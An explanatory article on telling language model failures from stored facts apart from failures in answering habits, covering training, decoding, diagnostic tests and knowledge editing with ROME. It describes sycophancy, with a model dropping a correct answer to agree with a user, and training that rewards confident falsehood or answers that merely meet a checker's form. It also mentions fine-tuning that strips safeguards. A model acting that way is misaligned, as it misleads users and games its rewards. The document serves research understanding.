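# Which language model failures come from stored content and which from inference behaviour

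## How a language model stores what it has learned and produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce whole answers by repeating this calculation. Their familiar failures include stating something false, printing a stranger's phone number, explaining how to make a poison and agreeing with a user who is wrong.

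Language model failures can come from stored content or from inference behaviour. Stored content is information about particular items, such as a fact, a passage or a procedure, that a model has only because certain texts were in its training data. Inference behaviour is a general tendency in how the model selects and expresses an answer, and it carries over to items that never appeared in training. The two causes need different fixes, since training a model to be more careful will not supply a fact it never had, and a general tendency to guess will remain after a web page is deleted from the training data.

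### Tokens, weights and layers

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an index number. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the tokenizer splits words in other languages more often. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

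A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has released, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is about 37 tokens per weight, far too much text to store word for word, so the model can keep most of it only as general patterns. The weights don't list facts as a database would. The same weights hold both facts and habits of answering, and nothing marks which weights do which job, so researchers need tests to tell whether a failure comes from stored facts or from those habits. Parametric knowledge is the usual term for what a model can produce from its weights alone, with no document or search result in the prompt (the text that the model receives).

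When a language model receives a prompt, it uses its weights to compute another set of numbers, called activations. These differ for every prompt and last only until the model has finished processing it.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the token's meaning, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, which the literature usually calls an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

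Attention moves information between positions in the text. To continue "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" correctly, for example, the model has to bring information from the title's tokens forward to the last word. For each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel.

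The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list of numbers at that position by a table of weights to produce a much longer list. It then applies a simple non-linear function (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by another table to return to the original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes attention as mainly routing information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. The division is not strict, but on this account the link between *A Room of One's Own* and Virginia Woolf would sit largely in MLP weights.

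Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and there is one such sum for every position in the text. If h₀ is the embedding at some position, and a and m are the outputs of attention and MLP in each layer, then after three layers the stream at that position holds

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers read from it and write to it, but the stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can measure what a single component contributed, remove that contribution, or add something the model did not compute. Several methods in later sections depend on this.

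After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Elhage and colleagues give an example in which the embedding and this last table, even with no layers in between, could capture that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Stored content can therefore be in more than one kind of component.

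### What each training stage rewards

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. Developers collect text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average penalty.

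This penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence on a web page trains the model exactly as a true one does. So does a sentence containing somebody's address. Developers therefore clean the text before training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists filters for harmful, private and copyrighted material, as well as the removal of duplicate documents, which a model would otherwise tend to memorise. Jurafsky and Martin note that large web datasets contain phone numbers and email addresses, and that attempts to filter them out do not always succeed.

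After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request about gravity. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, teaches the model to answer.

It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, and train the model on them with the same penalty as before, but computed only on the response tokens. The model lowers this penalty by imitating the example responses. Some of these are refusals of harmful requests, such as an example in Jurafsky and Martin that turns down a question about how to obtain another person's social security number. Jurafsky and Martin add that the exact choice of tasks may matter little, since the model seems to learn to follow instructions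 in general. That is inference behaviour in the sense used here, because the examples change how the model treats requests that were not among them.

In preference training, the model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and people, or another model, mark the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would choose. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

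This stage rewards the answer that somebody preferred, which may not be correct. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of preference pairs adapted from a public dataset. In one pair, which answers the question of what malaria is, the chosen answer gives a definition and the rejected one admits to not knowing. In another, which answers whether ketchup is a smoothie, the chosen answer falsely claims that Americans call all processed bottled foods smoothies, and the rejected answer is just "Yes." Such data may still help as long as the chosen answer is the better of the two, but it can also reward a model for sounding informative.

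The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem, and a checking program returns, say, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more probable relative to the rest. If every attempt is wrong, the model has no better attempt to learn from, so the method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The checker may test only the form of an answer, such as whether it exceeds thirty sentences, in which case a false answer that is long enough gets full reward.

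In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, Verma (2026) sums up the later stages of training as teaching form, taste and judgement, in that order. As a first approximation, stored content comes from pretraining, which has vastly more text to draw on, and inference behaviour comes from the later stages. But pretraining also instils general tendencies, and companies use fine-tuning to add specialist knowledge as well as to set a tone of voice. Knowing the stage in which a failure arose therefore doesn't establish whether stored content or inference behaviour caused it.

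### From probabilities to text

When a user sends a question, the chat software combines it with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the tokenizer splits the combined text into tokens. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one using a rule called decoding and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

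*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives Oasis a probability of 0.5, Blur 0.3 and Pulp 0.2, and that each name is a single token.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the answer is Oasis every time. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so if a hundred people ask, about fifty get Oasis, thirty get Blur and twenty get Pulp.

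Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw: the software divides every logit by the temperature, then applies softmax. Dividing by 0.5 doubles each logit. Because softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which total 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the figures in the table.

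| Decoding rule | Oasis | Blur | Pulp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

(The row for 0.5 adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The weights are the same in every row, but the share of wrong answers ranges from zero to more than half. If the figures for Oasis and Blur were swapped, greedy decoding would be wrong every time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut the chance of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.24. This is because temperature changes how far apart the candidates' probabilities are, but not their order.

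Greedy decoding and plain sampling both work poorly with real vocabularies, which hold many thousands of tokens. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, while in plain sampling the very improbable tokens, taken together, come up often enough to produce strange sentences. Developers mostly use a rule between the two. Whatever the rule, each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so once "Blur" has been chosen, the rest of the answer depends on it.

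The same is true of anything else in the prompt. A document or worked example that the user pastes in changes the activations, and often the answer, but not the weights. It has no effect on a new conversation unless the text is included again.

### Four failures and the interventions against them

A hallucination is a false statement made with no sign of doubt. For example, a model asked a quiz question about the Boardwalk club might wrongly answer "Blur" with as little hedging as it would name the capital of France.

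Leaked personal data is private information about a real person that a model reproduces from its training text. For example, a user types a name and the words "phone number", and the model completes the line with a working number from an old web page.

Dangerous knowledge is information that helps someone do serious harm. For example, a user asks which household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed and how to produce more of it, and the model gives usable directions.

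Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also includes mirroring the user's beliefs and values. For example, a model might correctly answer that February 2028 has 29 days, then apologise and agree when the user replies, "I think it's 28".

Developers have several ways to intervene, and each acts at a different point in the process described above.

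| Intervention | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes chosen content from the training text before the model learns from it. | Training data |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on selected examples, for instance of new facts or of refusals. | Weights |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model further in order to remove chosen content. | Weights |
| Knowledge editing | Makes a small, targeted change meant to replace one fact with another. | Weights |
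| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the residual stream or another internal signal while the model runs. | Activations |
| Retrieval | Finds relevant documents and places them in front of the model along with the question. | Prompt |

Filtering has to happen before training, so using it to fix a fault found after release means pretraining the model again, which can take months for a large commercial model. Steering and retrieval are easy to undo, because the model runs exactly as it did before once the added direction or documents are removed.

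## What it means for a failure to lie in stored content or in inference behaviour

The novelist Maria Edgeworth was born at Black Bourton in Oxfordshire, but she spent most of her life in Ireland and set several of her best-known books there. Suppose a user asks a chatbot where she was born, and it answers "Edgeworthstown, Ireland" with no sign of doubt. The same wrong answer could have different causes, which need different remedies. The training data may never have mentioned her birthplace, or may have included a web page that gave the wrong town. Or the data may have given the right birthplace, and the model still produced a place more typical of an Irish writer.

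### What would have to change

A failure lies in stored content if changing what the model has stored about the relevant item would end the failure without any change to the model's general tendencies. The change may add, correct or remove information, so missing facts count as well as false or dangerous ones. A failure lies in inference behaviour if changing a general tendency would end it without any change to what the model has stored about the item.

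Applying these definitions requires first deciding what would count as fixing the failure. If a chatbot gives the wrong birthplace for Edgeworth, answering "I don't know" instead would avoid the falsehood, but only "Black Bourton" would tell the user where Edgeworth was born. If "I don't know" is good enough, a developer can fix the failure either by adding the missing fact or by making the model more likely to say "I don't know" when it lacks the fact. Such a failure meets both definitions, so it would be a mistake to classify it under only one.

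Everything a model does depends on its weights, so a habit of guessing is stored just as much as a birthplace is. The definitions therefore classify a failure by what would have to change to end it, wherever in the network it arises. Tendencies can be located in the network too. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a median of about 5% of the attention heads and MLPs in the models tested. The two kinds of cause differ in how widely a change affects the model's answers. If a developer corrects Edgeworth's birthplace, the answers about Edgeworth change and those about other novelists should not, whereas training the model to hedge when unsure changes answers about thousands of people, including people who don't exist.

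### Competence, performance and Schulman's account

Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) drew a related distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Speakers lose track of long sentences, get distracted and make slips, so their speech is a poor guide to the grammar they know, but linguists still have to infer the grammar from it.

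The parallel with language models is only partial. Chomsky's competence is a system of rules that covers sentences nobody has yet spoken, and he explicitly rejected treating it as an inventory of items. Stored content, as used here, is much closer to an inventory. The slips he had in mind come from limits on memory and attention, whereas a chatbot's readiness to guess comes largely from its training. In both cases, though, a wrong output doesn't prove that the underlying knowledge is missing.

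Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this warning to machines, mainly to programs that classify images. He used two cases from psychology to show that further testing can either reveal a hidden competence or strengthen the case that it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, so poor motor control had been hiding what they knew. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to talk, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the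 competence for language, though some other obstacle might have remained.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same pair of terms to language models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a distinction closer to the one between stored content and inference behaviour in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he described a language model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training data, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs token predictions.

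In his example, the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already holds this fact learns only to give it as the answer. Suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", is not in the graph. Even though that answer is correct, training on it teaches the model to make up answers it has no basis for.

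Training can also cause the opposite error. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024), which discusses the same idea, describes a hypothetical annotator who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden and writes "I don't know" as the example answer. A model that has stored the name then learns to withhold it.

Schulman's account is a simplification, because a transformer has no separate graph and function. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar view from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. Further fine-tuning can quickly restore the hidden abilities.

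### Four tests and one wrong birthplace

Nobody can change a model's tendencies while holding every stored fact fixed, or the reverse, so researchers have to define the two kinds of failure indirectly. The distinction between encoding and recalling a fact helps. A model encodes a fact if some suitable context makes it reproduce the fact without outside help, and it recalls the fact if it does so in reply to an ordinary question.

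| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elicitation | Does a paraphrase or another decoding setting bring out the right answer? | The model encodes the fact. | The fact is probably missing or out of reach. |
| Carry-over | Does the failure appear on invented items? | A general tendency is at work. | The cause is probably particular to the item. |
| Supply | Does the failure vanish when the content is in the prompt? | The model can use the content but was not producing it unaided. | Some tendency overrides the content. |
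| Lasting removal | After a fix, does the failure stay away through unrelated further training? | The fix probably reached the cause. | The fix probably only covered it. |

In re-elicitation, a tester rewords the question about Edgeworth's birthplace without adding hints and asks it at several temperatures. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that about ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable results. If two of the ten produce "Black Bourton", the model seems to encode the fact but usually fail to recall it.

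A right answer can also be luck. If each attempt has a chance *p* of hitting the answer by accident, the chance of at least one hit in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.01, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one correct guess. Thirty paraphrases under three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 attempts, which raise the chance to 99%. A model's attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a tester who keeps trying will eventually credit the model with facts it doesn't have. The risk is greater when the answer is easy to guess. A model that guesses "Dublin" as the birthplace of every Irish writer will often be right, but it will hardly ever guess a village like Black Bourton.

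Wrong answers to every paraphrase tried don't prove that the model lacks a fact, because another paraphrase might have worked. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of errors that no rewording corrects as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach. A model that met a fact only two or three times in training may produce it under one wording and no other. More training on that fact would then end the failure without changing any general tendency. Re-elicitation can therefore show that a fact isn't missing, but another test is needed to show that a general tendency caused the failure.

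The natural test is whether the failure carries over to invented people. The tester makes up forty Irish novelists, checks that no real person has the same name, and asks the model where each was born. No training text can have stated the birthplace of Brigid Kilvarra, so if the model confidently names an Irish town for her and for thirty of the others, it is guessing from the type of person. Its guesses may draw on real knowledge, such as where Irish surnames are common, but its tendency to state them as fact is general.

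If the model instead replies that it has never heard of Kilvarra, it may still guess about Edgeworth because her name is familiar. A model can avoid guessing about unfamiliar names and still guess about people on whom it has only partial information. A better set of questions would include real but obscure writers.

In the supply test, the tester pastes "Maria Edgeworth was born at Black Bourton, Oxfordshire" above the question. If the model then answers correctly, that rules out a tendency strong enough to override a plain statement in the prompt. It does not show that the model lacked the fact, because the pasted sentence would help just as much if the model had encoded the birthplace but failed to recall it. If the error persists, the cause may be mundane, such as the relevant sentence being buried in a very long document.

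When a model has dangerous knowledge, the failure is that it has the content at all, so the test shows what remains after the content is removed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data they used to train models. The models lacked the knowledge when asked, but could still use it when the researchers put it in the prompt. Filtering had removed the stored content but not the general ability to work with it.

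The test of lasting removal checks whether a fix holds after further training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model until it reliably answers "Black Bourton", then trains it further on cookery recipes, and it goes back to answering "Edgeworthstown". The recipes contain nothing about Edgeworth, so whatever produces the old answer must have survived the fix. It might be a stored link between the writer and the town, or a habit of guessing, and the test doesn't show which.

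Further training also causes ordinary forgetting, which could erase a sound correction or content that the fix had merely hidden. The developer should therefore put an unfixed copy of the model through the same training recipes for comparison. Training on text about the same subject as the fix is a tougher test, but the result is harder to interpret because the text may teach the model the content again.

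In this imagined case, the diagnosis depends mostly on re-elicitation and carry-over. The model encodes the birthplace and readily invents birthplaces for people who never lived, so the fault lies mainly in inference behaviour. Training it on Black Bourton might correct this answer but leave it just as likely to be wrong about another obscure novelist. If no paraphrase had produced the right birthplace, and the model had declined to answer about both the invented novelists and the obscure real ones, a missing or false stored fact would have been the better diagnosis.

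### The argument for sorting failures

The case for sorting failures before trying to mend them rests on three premises:

1. A failure has a dominant cause, in stored content or in inference behaviour.
2. The tests identify that cause.
3. A remedy works reliably only if it acts on that cause.

If all this holds, a developer who has run the tests can discard most of the available interventions without trying them.

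Premise 1 is doubtful whenever a failure needs two conditions. A model that hallucinates about a missing fact must both lack the fact and answer anyway. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, 36% of the questions that models got wrong stayed wrong under every paraphrase, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty at least once on nearly all the rest of these questions. Calling either condition the dominant cause of those errors would be arbitrary.

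Calling stored content or inference behaviour the dominant cause makes more sense for a group of failures than for a single one. Given a hundred wrong answers, one can ask how many could be corrected only by changing the content, how many only by changing the behaviour, how many by either change, and how many only by both together. These proportions are more useful to a developer than a verdict on each answer.

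"Identify" is too strong a word in premise 2, because the tests only narrow down the cause. Re-elicitation, carry-over and supply all work through the prompt, so they could all miss a fact that might be in the weights but that no question the tester thinks of can reach. Several tests that agree are better evidence than one, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

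Even given Premise 3, a remedy that works is weak evidence that the error had the cause the remedy was designed for. If retrieval corrects an error, for example, the model may still have stored the fact. Kim and colleagues found that methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors that no paraphrase could correct, but a larger share of the errors that some paraphrase could. If such methods worked only by filling gaps in the model's knowledge, we would expect the opposite. A remedy that fails is weak evidence too, because retrieval may have found the wrong page.

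Some remedies also work without changing the cause. A program that blocks any output containing a phone number prevents a leak while leaving the number in the weights. That may be reliable enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but once the company releases the weights, anybody can run the model without the program. Safeguards inside the weights can also be easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues report that users can undo existing ones with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, whereas their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. Whether a remedy has to change the cause therefore depends partly on who will control the model afterwards.

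With these corrections, the argument supports a more modest practice, in which a developer uses a diagnosis to decide which remedies to try first and which apparent successes to distrust.

### Misconceptions, biases and memorised guesses

Some failures are hard to assign to either category, even with good evidence. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that targeted popular misconceptions. They used the term *imitative falsehoods* for false answers that a model produces because people often write them. The larger models of the time tended to do worse on these questions, as one would expect if they had learned their training text more thoroughly.

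A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked a model in OpenAI's playground, a page for trying out models, what happens if you break a mirror. The model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, and it gave the same answer when the prompt introduced the speaker as Jim, an educated man with encyclopedic knowledge. The comment also quotes another exchange, in which the prompt asked for the truth and the reply was that no one really knows for sure.

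When a model says that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, it is faithfully recalling a well-known saying. If it held nothing else on the subject, the failure would lie in stored content, and correcting that content would be the only way to make it answer truthfully. But the training data surely also contain many pages that call the belief a superstition. A model that has learned from both stores the saying and the correction, so the failure lies in which one it selects when asked a plain question. If some rewording of the question brings out "nothing happens", the model has stored the correction. Asking about an invented superstition would also help locate the failure. A model that predicts bad luck for anyone who spills ink on a Thursday has a general habit of playing along with folklore, and removing the saying about mirrors would not fix that habit.

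Social bias is inference behaviour by these definitions, though it may seem to be stored content on a vast scale because models learn it from millions of pretraining texts. Suppose a model, asked for short stories about a nurse, makes the nurse a woman almost every time. Removing any thousand of the texts from which it learned this association would make no difference, and the failure necessarily passes the carry-over test because the nurses are all invented. The bias also fits the hypothesis that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities, since there is no short list of documents to filter out.

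"Most nurses are women" can be seen as a fact about a particular item, the nursing profession, and in many countries it is true. The association helps the model answer correctly when a user asks what share of nurses are women. It does harm when the model repeatedly applies it to characters in stories whose sex nobody has specified. Erasing the association would make the model worse at answering the statistical question, so the remedy has to change how the model uses it.

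A failure can also change from one kind to the other during training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In its illustration, a model asked about the highest mountain suggests that Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and ends with the correct answer, "Mount Everest". Because the final answer is right, standard reinforcement learning rewards the whole text, including the sentence about Arizona.

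Researchers trained six open models on trivia questions and on questions about a collection of stories, and took false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers. To test whether a model had memorised a false statement, they wrote a multiple-choice question with that statement as one of the four options. The memorisation score is the average rate at which later versions of the model picked the statement, minus the rate just before the model trained on it. For comparison, they did the same with false statements from questions that the models never trained on.

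The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for statements that had shared in a reward and 0.17 for the others. On the trivia questions, retracting a statement made almost no difference, with a gap of at most 0.18 points in every model. The scores don't measure how often users would see these errors, because picking a false option from a list is easier than volunteering it. But after training, the models also became much more likely to write the statements themselves.

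If training had only made the models more willing to assert falsehoods in general, their scores on the untrained questions should have risen too. Those scores barely moved, so the gain is specific to particular statements and counts as stored content, even though it began as guesswork. The models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain on the statements they had memorised. Correcting those statements one at a time would fix the errors already in the weights, but another round of the same training would add new ones because its reward still depends only on the final answer.

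## Locating and changing a single stored fact

If a model stores facts separately, a developer should be able to change one without changing the others. Knowledge editing methods are designed to do this, so they also test how separate the facts are. An edit can fail by changing the answer to only one wording of the question, or by changing other facts as well.

Researchers usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. For example, CounterFact, a widely used collection of test edits, includes the fact that the mother tongue (the relation) of the actress Danielle Darrieux (the subject) is French (the object). The edit replaces French with English. The new answer is deliberately false because, as Pohl, Ploner and Akbik explain in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), unedited models often already rate a true answer highly, and an edit that only has to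 strengthen such an answer is too easy a test.

### Tracing where the model recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one method for finding where a model recalls a fact and another for changing it. The first, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation while the model predicts "French".
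2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name. The model can no longer tell whom the sentence is about, so the probability of "French" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but overwrite one activation, at one position and in one layer, with its value from the clean run. The model then continues as usual.

If the probability of "French" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the answer. Suppose the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the restoration. The noise lowered the probability by 0.8, and restoring this one activation raised it by 0.4. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows where the information is.

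Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, MLPs accounted for at most 6.6 points and attention for at most 1.6. Activations at the end of the prompt also mattered in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

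The researchers concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve stored facts about a subject as soon as the model has processed the name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. If so, the model has already retrieved "French" at the last token of "Darrieux", before it processes the word "is".

### How ROME writes a new fact

The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP as a store of keys and values, which are different from those in attention. The MLP's first table of weights and its non-linear function produce a long list of numbers called the key. Multiplying the key by the second table, W, gives the MLP's output, called the value. If *k* is the key for Danielle Darrieux, then W*k* is what the MLP adds to the residual stream at her name. To change the fact, ROME changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

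The first step is to find the key for "Danielle Darrieux". The researchers generate 50 short random texts with the model, add her name to the end of each, and average the keys at the last token of her name. The average, k\*, depends little on any one text.

The next step is to find the new value, v\*, a list of numbers that replaces the MLP's output at the last token of the name. An optimisation procedure adjusts these numbers until the model completes the sentence with "English", while the weights stay fixed at this stage. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model still describes her as an actress.

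Finally, ROME changes the table of weights:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C describes how keys usually vary, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Λ is a column of numbers and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a table the same size as W in which every row is a multiple of that row. Such a table has rank one, which gives the method its name.

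Multiplying the new table by k\* shows that it works. The denominator cancels, leaving W′k\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. For any other key *k*, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction measures how much the other key resembles Darrieux's. If it is 0.02 for Charlie Chaplin, the output at his name moves by 2% of the full change, which should do no harm. If it is 0.4 for another French actress, the model may start to describe her as an English speaker too.

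The key comes from the name, not the question, so the MLP produces much the same new value whenever Darrieux's name appears, even if the user asks where she was born. Later layers have to restrict the use of that value to questions about language.

### Reliability, generalisation and locality

Researchers judge an edit by three measures. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Locality is how often answers the edit should not affect stay the same. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) defines locality as agreement with the unedited model, so these answers should stay the same even if they were wrong before the edit.

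| Measure | Example prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Generalisation | What language did Danielle Darrieux grow up speaking? | English |
| Locality, other subject | The mother tongue of Léon Blum is | French |
| Locality, other relation | Danielle Darrieux was born in | Bordeaux |

ROME did well on these measures at first. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and counted an edit as reliable if it made the new answer more probable than the old one. Nearly all the edits were reliable, and the new answer was also more probable on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the original answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was just as reliable, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%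 because it often gave them the new answer too.

These results suggest that facts are fairly separate, but Meng and colleagues also found that edits work in one direction only. Changing a model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so the two directions need separate edits. ROME therefore changes something narrower than a fact in the ordinary sense.

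The locality test in CounterFact also changes the subject and keeps the relation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset that mostly keeps the subject and changes the relation. In the paper's example, an edit changes the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, and the model then answers other questions about the Games with "Los Angeles". ROME scored only 37.4 out of 100 on one of the paper's locality measures in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Such errors are to be expected from ROME because its key does not depend on the question.

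### Does a fact have an address?

ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing, because tracing pointed to the middle MLPs and edits there worked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this held for individual facts. If tracing finds the layer that stores Darrieux's mother tongue, an edit to that layer should work better than an edit elsewhere.

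"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J could already recall, then edited each one at several layers. It measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the usual target of the ROME editing method in this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

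ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

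One explanation is that each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so an edit at layer 6 can add enough in favour of "English" to outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add in favour of "French". Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

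A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the place edited. Tracing may still correctly show where the model normally gets its answer, but that may not be the best place to change the answer. A fact can also count as stored content without having its own separate location, as long as some change to the weights affects that fact and little else.

Pan and colleagues think the problem comes from tracing whole layers. They instead changed only the weights attached to the individual neurons (single numbers in an MLP's key) that contributed most to the old answer. Their method scored 84.2 on locality, compared with 37.4 for ROME, and was just as reliable. However, the edited model's text became more repetitive, and the gain in locality may come from changing fewer weights rather than from finding where the fact is stored.

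### Ordinary questions and a thousand edits

The early tests also scored answers generously. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three existing quiz datasets. They used six editing methods to correct answers that a model had got wrong, then let the model answer normally. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Success rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, with ROME at 58.5%.

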